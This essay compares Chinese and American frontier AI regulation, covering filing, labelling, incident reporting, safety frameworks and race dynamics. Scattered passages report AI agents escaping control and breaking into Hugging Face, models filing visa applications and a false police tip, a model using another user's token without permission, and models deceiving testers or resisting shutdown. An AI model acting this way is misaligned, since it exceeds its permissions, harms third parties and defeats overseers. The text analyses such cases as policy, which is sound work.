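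The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. One in 2025 first targeted unfiled models and poor control of training data, then AI-made rumours, pornography and impersonation, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of that year's rules. By June 2025, platforms under the Shanghai regulator had removed more than 820,000 items and 2,700 AI agents. The same month, the regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with invented characters, because the characters produced vulgar content. Labelling has since become a priority. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC punished apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules, though this comes from a small news site.

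These numbers show that the regulator is busy, but they are mostly counts of offensive content. They don't show whether companies carry out the laborious parts of the standard, such as checking every data source twice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far regulators could enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and how quickly companies replace their models.

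### Rules in instalments

Chinese regulators usually write a narrow rule for a product that already worries them, then revise it or add another. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and rules for deepfakes in January 2023. After ChatGPT set off a rush of Chinese imitators, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Companies held back their chatbots for months while they waited for the final version, according to a Reuters article in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and released several major products soon afterwards.

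The CAC softened the measures between the draft and the final text. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version requires them only to take effective steps to improve the data, and it exempts research and other uses that don't reach the public.

The 2023 measures set general duties but contained few numbers. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance, supplied the numbers later. It published a first set of requirements in February 2024, available in translation from AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and a draft national standard that May. The final standard, published in April 2025, turned the general duties into a settled test less than two years after the measures.

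Lawmakers have moved more slowly. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first basic Chinese law with a clause on AI. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the clause commits the government to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, which doesn't in itself require anything of companies. The new penalties matter more, because regulators no longer have to start with a warning for a first offence. They can now impose a fine at once, and the most serious failures carry fines of up to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for a responsible manager, as Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* explains.

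The clearest recent example of the method is China's rules on human-like AI, in force since July 2026, which cover chatbots that act as friends or partners. The December 2025 draft required services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to step in if users showed extreme distress or signs of addiction, according to *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026). It also required providers to carry out a safety assessment at launch and again when they reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The draft allowed minors to use emotional companions with a guardian's consent, but China later banned AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the research group Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

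### Political control and severe risks

None of the 31 risk types in the national standard covers a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Some dangerous answers would count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the standard has no test of what a model can do. A speaker in *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, noted in 2024 that TC260 discussed frontier risks at length in its first safety framework but left them out of its draft standard. He thought the final standard might include them, but it does not.

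Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build working software attacks. A Chinese company could file a model with the same weakness and still pass every required test.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers severe risks. The first version, released in September 2024, included the possibility of future AI copying itself, acquiring resources and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, added that this scenario could begin with a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and it introduced a principle of "preventing loss of control". It also covered the misuse of open-weight models and included a scheme for grading risks. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the Communist Party's concern with online content was as strong as ever in the new version.

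TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, nine days before Xi's state visit to Washington began, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version gives more space to AI agents. Under it, companies should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, points out that the framework covers both models that deceived their testers or resisted being shut down and threats to the state's ideological security. The framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk of AI, which is a trade grievance and will probably be seen as one by Americans.

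No version of the framework is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said regulators may still use version 3.0 as a benchmark when supervising products. That possibility gives companies in China some reason to follow the framework, since the same officials decide whether their filings succeed.

Two other initiatives have less official force. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Longterm Wiki says was launched in February 2025, brings together existing research institutions and represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. It has no power to inspect a company or delay a model. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer should add safeguards if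 its model crosses the framework's "yellow line", and stop deploying or developing the model if it crosses the "red line". The framework is voluntary, like the commitments American laboratories make, and resembles those commitments much more than it resembles anything in the filing system. In August 2026 Concordia announced in AI Safety in China that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own risk monitor, but the monitor is unofficial and the announcement did not require anyone to act.

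| Document | Date | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes, providers of public services |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Yes, online service providers |
| National standard on generative AI | November 2025 | Formally only recommended, but it supports filing |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes, though the AI clause is addressed to the government |
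| Rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Yes, providers of those services |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2025 and 2026 | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | July 2025 | No |
| National standard on AI agents | In preparation | It would |

The planned agent standard matters most for severe risks. In May 2026 the CAC and two economic ministries named "operational loss of control" as a danger of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. Standards officials have since approved a project to write a mandatory safety standard for agents. *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (MLex, 2026) reported that the standard would extend Chinese regulation beyond content and training data to systems that act on their own.

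It is hard to judge how urgent Chinese officials consider loss of control. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September 2026 about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack outside systems. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, gave loss of control only "medium-low priority" in a report that AI Safety in China summarized, because it thought the danger very severe but unlikely soon. The pass marks in the mandatory standard will be better evidence than either statement, once TC260 publishes them.

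### Seeing models before release

The filing requirement hasn't stopped Chinese companies from releasing models. The number of filed services nearly tripled in fifteen months, and the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the American ones. The shortage of chips explains that gap better than the filing requirement does. Filing delays were worst in 2023, when companies didn't yet know the rules.

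China has shown that a government can examine hundreds of AI services a year without halting the industry, but there is much less evidence that filing prevents harm. The CAC publishes lists of the services that completed the process, and these lists don't show how many companies fixed or abandoned a dangerous product along the way.

Many Americans would call a filing system censorship, and China's largely is. An American official who could hold back a chatbot until its answers were acceptable could punish a company for its politics, and the courts would probably object on free-speech grounds. But a government can test a model without controlling the views expressed in its answers. Congress could require developers of the strongest models to give CAISI access a few weeks before release, and limit the tests to a few abilities, such as designing pathogens or attacking computer networks. If CAISI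 had not finished by a fixed date, the company could release the model. If CAISI found a grave danger, it would need a judge's approval to delay the release.

The Chinese system is weakest before release. A laboratory can train a model and use it for its own research for months before it has to file with the CAC. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A filing required only when a product reaches the public does nothing about agents that escape during testing. An American filing requirement should therefore apply earlier, when a company begins using a powerful model internally or when a training run passes a set amount of compute. Chinese ministries considered something similar in August 2025, when they consulted on ethics rules that would require outside experts to review research on highly autonomous decision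 systems.

Cost is also a fair objection, because large companies can afford lawyers and testers more easily than small ones. China's lighter registration for products built on a model already filed with regulators is a sensible answer, and the United States could copy it almost unchanged. A start-up that sells a tutoring app based on someone else's tested model shouldn't have to test the model again unless it has heavily retrained it, since retraining can remove safeguards.

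### Reporting incidents

Rules that the CAC issued in September 2025 require most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial regulator within four hours of discovering it. The same month, TC260 published a guide that applies the idea to generative AI. It sorts incidents into four grades by whom they affect, how much business they disrupt and how much they harm society. For the upper three grades, a provider should report immediately if the problem occurs five times in 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have bad social effects. The last condition is very vague, but an engineer could apply the other two without legal advice.

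No known public data show how many AI incidents Chinese companies have reported under the guide, or what regulators did with the reports. The argument for copying the guide therefore rests mainly on experience elsewhere. Since 2022, for instance, American banks have had to tell their regulators about serious computer incidents within 36 hours. Such reports let a regulator notice when several companies have the same problem, which no single company can see.

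China's definition of an incident wouldn't suit the United States. The guide treats a serious violation of socialist core values as the same kind of incident as a massive data leak, and AI Safety in China found that it mentions frontier risks only briefly. An American definition could include a model escaping its test environment, the theft of a model's weights, and a model giving substantial help with a serious crime. It should cover incidents inside the laboratory as well as in public products. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and a federal rule could build on that.

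Companies might respond to a reporting deadline by looking less carefully for incidents. The Chinese deadline starts when an operator discovers or learns of an incident, and a company that keeps poor records of what its agents do may never discover one. Lawyers will also worry that a prompt report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Congress could address both problems by requiring developers of the strongest models to keep detailed logs and by barring plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, though the company would still be liable for the damage. Four hours is probably too short for a full account, but a company could send a brief description and a contact number in that time.

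### Labelling what AI makes

Labelling is the easiest Chinese practice to observe, because anyone can open an app and look for the label. The main Chinese AI platforms published their labelling methods soon after the rules took effect, and more than 30 companies in Shanghai began testing whether they could read each other's hidden labels. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) lists labelling as one of two causes of the increase in enforcement in 2026. So large companies can comply with labelling rules, and a regulator can catch some of those that don't.

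It is much less certain that labels protect people from deception. A scammer won't label a forged video, and a screenshot usually loses the original file's metadata. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the label out. People who get used to labels may also trust anything without one.

Labels can still help with most AI-generated content, which is not meant to defraud anyone. A newspaper could check a picture before printing it, and a developer could keep machine-written text out of its next training set. California has passed laws that require providers of generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, sound and video and to offer a free detection tool. A similar federal rule would spare companies from having to comply with a different law in each state. It should cover only realistic images, sound and video, because requiring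 labels on every AI-assisted email would annoy people and teach them to ignore the labels. Labeling would not reduce the risk of a severe accident, so Congress should not let it replace testing or incident reports.

### Regulating in small steps

The best argument for regulating in small steps is that Chinese regulators have often had to change their minds. In 2023 they worried about what chatbots would write, but by 2026 they were worried about agents that act, and they could start on a new standard without reopening the old measures. The European Union instead wrote one large AI law, and in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Mills notes. Chinese companies have had rules to follow, however imperfect, throughout that time.

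Chinese officials can move fast partly because they face so few constraints. The Cyberspace Administration of China doesn't need a majority in a legislature, and companies rarely fight it in court. This speed also burdens companies, because a single chatbot may have to satisfy the algorithm rules, the generative AI measures, the labelling rules and now the rules on human-like services, each with its own procedure. Chinese scholars have been drafting proposals for a general AI law, which suggests that some of them want more order.

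Congress often goes years without revisiting a law, so a small first step could easily become the only one. Congress could guard against this by having the law expire after perhaps three years, which would force it to return to the subject. Since 2024, U.S. courts have also been less willing to accept an agency's reading of a vague law. Congress could therefore write duties such as giving access before release and reporting incidents into the law itself, and expressly authorize CAISI to set and revise the test questions and thresholds after public comment. In China, TC260 published its first refusal tests about six months after the measures they support took effect, and American companies would not be worse off if they also learned their duties before the details of the tests.

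## How the United States governs frontier AI, and what China could take from it

No federal law requires an American developer to show the government a frontier model before releasing it. Companies decide for themselves which abilities would be too dangerous, test their models for those abilities, and publish much of what they find. California now requires some of these practices by law, and New York and Illinois are following. Federal officials rely mostly on companies' cooperation, although since October they have described some of that cooperation as compulsory.

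China's arrangement is nearly the reverse. A Chinese company must satisfy its regulator when it launches a chatbot, but the public learns little more than that the service is on a list. Beijing therefore has little to learn from American enforcement but could learn much more from what American companies tell outsiders.

### From training to release

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the dangerous abilities they will look for in a new model and the protections they will add if they find them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. OpenAI says it will have safeguards in place before it releases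 a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

The company's staff then test the model against these thresholds with hacking exercises, questions about laboratory work with pathogens, and the sort of research task an AI engineer might do. They often test a version without its trained refusals, because a determined criminal may find a way around them. Several developers also invite outside specialists such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour. The company chooses these evaluators, and Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that the big developers can limit the evaluators' access or do without them altogether.

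The government can test the model too, if the company agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and by the time of the 2026 signings CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert.

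Trump added another voluntary step on 2 June with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order says that its section on this process does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

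Officials finished the details in August but did not plan to publish them. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the list of trusted partners. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it is harder to see why the list of partners should be, because a company on it gets a commercial advantage over one that isn't. The classified test also covers only cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous solely because of the information it could provide about pathogens.

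If the company is satisfied, it publishes a system card and releases the model in stages, often to selected partners first and the general public last. It can stop at any stage. It can also keep a model for its own researchers, in which case hardly any American rules apply except California's.

### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state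 can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

The company still sets its own thresholds. A developer could publish a lax framework, follow it faithfully and comply with the law.

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. A developer must tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the weights of a company's best model, and the company could have nothing to report under this definition. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

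New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits from 2028. California added SB 813 this autumn. The state's new laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an account of the autumn's changes by the law firm Crowell & Moring. That process should help because nobody yet has much experience of auditing a frontier laboratory.

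| Step | Voluntary or required? |
|---|---|
| Set danger thresholds | Company chooses them; California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Company chooses the tests; California requires a summary |
| Invite outside evaluators | Voluntary; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Give CAISI or the NSA access | Voluntary |
| Publish a system card | California requires a basic report; the rest is voluntary |
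| Release in stages | Voluntary |
| Report serious incidents | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027; the White House also demands it, without stated penalties |

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to weaken state laws of this kind. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on them, so in December Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's attempts has been a statute. They may still have had some effect, since Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the suits involving xAI and the Justice Department.

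Technology companies reasonably complain about conflicting state rules, which cost small firms more than large ones. But the state laws on frontier models are fairly similar, and they apply mainly to companies that can easily afford the legal work. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed federal law that would stop new state rules for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

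### Washington since September

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an external auditor, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee both. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out.

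Administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the companies as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the milestones do not include publishing the auditors' findings, and auditors that a company hires to report to its board may never share them with anyone else.

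The White House took a harder line on AI incidents in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications on a government website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. The group called this "not optional" in a statement printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), but named no penalty for companies that failed to report.

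It is doubtful whether this amounts to a law in any useful sense. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported eight days later that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements. In mid-November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, task force members urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, hoping that companies would report more of them. In about five weeks, the administration had gone from warning companies that reporting was compulsory to offering them a reason to do it. The second approach may well produce more reports, because an engineer who finds a breach will call the government sooner if the company's lawyers aren't afraid of the consequences.

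The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has firmer legal powers and is investigating several AI companies. If a company publishes a safety promise and secretly breaks it, the FTC could treat that as deceiving customers. Published promises therefore have some force that private ones lack, but this also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

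CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is poorly equipped to take on more work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention, but they could also tempt officials to suppress an awkward finding about an American company. Without published reports, outsiders would have no way to notice.

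Congress may act on frontier AI next year. Democrats won both houses in November, and in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its first version would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement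 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to end a filibuster, and neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A bill will therefore need Republican votes, and Democrats will probably have to give up some of its stricter parts to get them.

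### What one system card reveals

Anthropic published a system card of about 200 pages for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Much of it is reassuring, as one would expect from the company that sells the model. The passages in which Anthropic admits that its tests had stopped working are more useful.

Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all of Anthropic's hacking exercises, so they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. The automated tests of AI research had a similar problem. To decide whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for automating research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. This is weak evidence for an important conclusion, because the respondents were judging their own employer's product. Readers can recognize this weakness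 only because Anthropic published its method.

Apollo Research tested early versions of the model for a few days and found no egregious misbehaviour. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's real tendencies without considerably more work. The card also describes Opus 4.6 finding another user's access token and using it without permission to finish a task. A test that checked only whether the task was done would have counted this as a success. Sayash Kapoor, a Berkeley researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that this is why evaluators have to look at every step an agent took.

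Anthropic even disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the software for testing it, and that a misaligned model could have exploited this.

A pass mark would have hidden all of this. A Chinese company that reports 97 per cent safe answers under the national standard doesn't tell its regulator whether the test still measures anything. The American practice is weak in a different way, because the company decides what goes into the card and few outsiders can repeat the tests. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets companies black out trade secrets and security details, and readers can't judge whether a particular omission was justified.

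### Comparing American and Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Eight outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

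| Company | Country | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | US | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | US | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.98 |

The big gap is between the top three companies and everyone else. Z.ai scored slightly above Meta, but the difference is too small to mean anything. The three companies that disclose most are all American, but the table does not show that American companies in general are more careful than Chinese ones.

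Companies also score higher on the index if they govern themselves and tell the public about it. The summer 2025 edition acknowledged that this puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage, because such disclosure is less customary in China and companies there already answer to a regulator. A Chinese company that gave a thorough safety assessment only to the CAC would get little credit for it. The December grades are a year old, and since then California's law has taken effect and Anthropic has rewritten its framework.

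Concordia AI tests the models themselves, so a developer's reluctance to publish matters less. Its risk monitor runs existing tests on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model gets one score for dangerous capabilities and another for safety, such as how reliably it refuses harmful requests. The monitor combines the two into a risk index, so a highly capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests can score better than a weaker one that complies with them. But the monitor has the usual weakness of published tests, and it doesn't count protections outside the model, such as staff who watch for misuse. This omission understates the safety of closed services, though it matters less for open-weight models.

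In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from both countries against the yellow and red lines in the framework it wrote with Concordia. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. DeepSeek reported safety tests of its R1 model in a *Nature* paper that September. So Chinese researchers can run dangerous-capability tests and publish the results. Most Chinese companies don't routinely do so for each new model, and no Chinese rule requires them to.

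### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Critics of the American approach say that companies keep voluntary promises only until doing so hurts their business. Anthropic is a good example. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Anthropic now says it would consider a delay if it were leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, but otherwise expects to continue.

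Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and no company could achieve the strongest security measures alone. It replaced the pledge with a public plan for improving its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

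These reasons are serious, and the point about the tests fits what Anthropic found with Opus 4.6 that same month. But Anthropic could have made the argument about competitors just as well in 2023, when it made the promise. The difference now was that keeping the promise might soon require a large sacrifice. The new condition also leaves Anthropic to judge how far ahead it is, and a company in a close race will rarely think it is far enough ahead to stop. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a similar escape clause, which lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

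California's law would not have prevented the change. A large developer has to follow its current framework, but it can rewrite that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The episode is still a better argument for disclosure than against it, because anyone could compare the two versions and see what had been removed, as journalists did at once. A private understanding between a company and a ministry could have weakened just as much without outsiders knowing. The sensible course for Beijing is to copy the contents of American frameworks but make their thresholds binding, which Chinese regulators have the power to do. Competition would still create pressure to loosen the rules, as the CAC's softening of its 2023 rules suggests, because a government that wants to catch up with the United States faces the same temptation as a company that wants to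 beat its rival.

### Thresholds and public system cards

Explicit danger thresholds would be the easiest American practice for China to adopt. Chinese regulators already like numbers, and the mandatory standard for AI agents that officials are preparing would be a natural place for them. The thresholds should describe what a model can do, because the American figure for training compute would miss many Chinese models. A common estimate of training compute is

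C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, and the company trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 32×10⁹ × 15.5×10¹² ≈ 3×10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3 per cent of California's threshold. Newer Chinese models have probably used more, but they would need to have used over thirty times as much to fall under the law.

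A threshold based on ability could have covered Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, because of its simulated attack on a company network. The regulator could publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret, so that companies would know the standard but could not train their models on the questions.

Public system cards would be harder, but the companies already do some of the work for their filings. The CAC could keep the political tests confidential and require companies to publish the rest, including any tests on weapons, hacking and loss of control. China has done something similar with pollution. Since 2014 large factories have had to publish their emissions, often hourly, and a Beijing environmental group puts the figures on a public map. Local officials disliked this, but the central government found it useful for citizens to watch factories those officials had protected.

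Cards might also help Chinese developers abroad. The most detailed public account of a Chinese model's dangers now often comes from CAISI, and a bank in Brazil or Indonesia that wants to use GLM-5.2 would benefit from reading Z.ai's own account as well. But a frank card can embarrass its publisher. The first Chinese company to admit that its tests no longer work would look worse than competitors that kept quiet, so the CAC would have to require cards from all the leading developers at once.

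### Evaluators who don't work for the company

Americans use "independent evaluator" to mean one that is independent of the company it evaluates, and ideally of the government too. China could have evaluators that are independent of companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, but it doesn't depend on DeepSeek or Alibaba for its income.

Chinese car safety offers some encouragement. A state-owned research centre has run China's main crash-test programme since 2006, and for years critics complained that it gave nearly every car a high rating. Insurance companies then backed a rival programme. In 2019 the rival published a poor result for the Volkswagen Passat, which was built by a joint venture with a state-owned carmaker and had earned five stars in the older programme. The result spread quickly online, and the authorities let it stand. The insurers had money at stake because they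 paid for the injuries, and they were criticizing a car's safety rather than government policy.

AI has no equivalent of the insurers yet. But Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies that rely on a model would also have reason to want an honest test of it, and Beijing could let them pay for one. If the results went only to the ministry that promotes the industry, the evaluators would soon learn which findings it wanted. CAISI's recent silence suggests that the United States faces this danger too.

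### Whistle-blowers and open criticism

California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report one inside the company. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who finds a serious problem may have no protection under the law.

The idea has official support in China, at least on paper. In 2019 the State Council called for a whistle-blower system in regulated industries, with large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious dangers. A few months later the police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning a private group of fellow doctors about a new disease that turned out to be Covid-19. He had gone outside official channels, but not to the press. The authorities withdrew the reprimand after his death.

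A Chinese scheme would therefore probably work only if staff reported to the authorities. A lab engineer could tell the CAC in confidence that the company had hidden a test result, and the regulator could reward the engineer and fine the company. This would be useful because a company can fake a filing much more easily than it can keep all its staff quiet. The scheme would fail when the regulator or a senior official wanted the problem hidden.

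In September an Anthropic engineer resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and the Associated Press notes that Trump made a series of policy changes afterwards. Other events, including the summer's agent break-ins, pushed him in the same direction, so it is impossible to say how much the resignation influenced him. But American officials had to respond to a warning that neither they nor the company had chosen to publish.

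The Party is unlikely to allow this for long. In 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released a documentary on air pollution, *Under the Dome*, and the new environment minister praised it. It drew a huge audience, and Chinese websites removed it within about a week. The government later cleaned up much of the air in Beijing, so it had evidently accepted much of the criticism, but it wouldn't let a private citizen set the agenda. An AI researcher in Shanghai who publishes a technical paper on how a model evades its controls may therefore be safe, while one who tells a large audience that the national AI plan is moving too fast probably won't be.

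## Why each side races, and when restraint is rational

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected its competitors to carry on. Officials in Washington and Beijing reason similarly about each other, so any rule that slows a developer down meets the objection that the other country won't slow down. That objection is sometimes right, depending mostly on how dangerous racing is and what each government believes about the other.

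### The security dilemma

States face a security dilemma when steps that one takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. This can happen even if neither is aggressive, because each government can see roughly what the other could do with a technology but can't be sure what it intends. Each therefore prepares for the worst, which alarms the other.

Washington presents its limits on chip sales to China as a defence against a military rival. In July Xi said that AI should always stay under human control, then opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", which Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* interpreted as a jab at the chip limits. He has responded to them by pushing for a self-sufficient Chinese AI industry, which gives Washington more to worry about because China would need fewer American suppliers.

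Even proposals to slow down arouse suspicion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. A China Daily editorial described his call and similar ones from OpenAI and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reported. Amodei had given Chinese readers some grounds for suspicion, because he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, Beijing has little reason to rely on the promise to slow down later.

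The fear is strongest among people who think the winner's lead would be decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. One would let a state subdue its rivals in most conflicts but leave their nuclear deterrent intact. The other, a "strategic monopoly", would remove the deterrent as well, for instance by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere. No one has shown that AI can do this, and a half-year lead in test scores is very different from having a fleet of sensors that can track submarines, but a government may be afraid even without proof.

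### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first mathematical models of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

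A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

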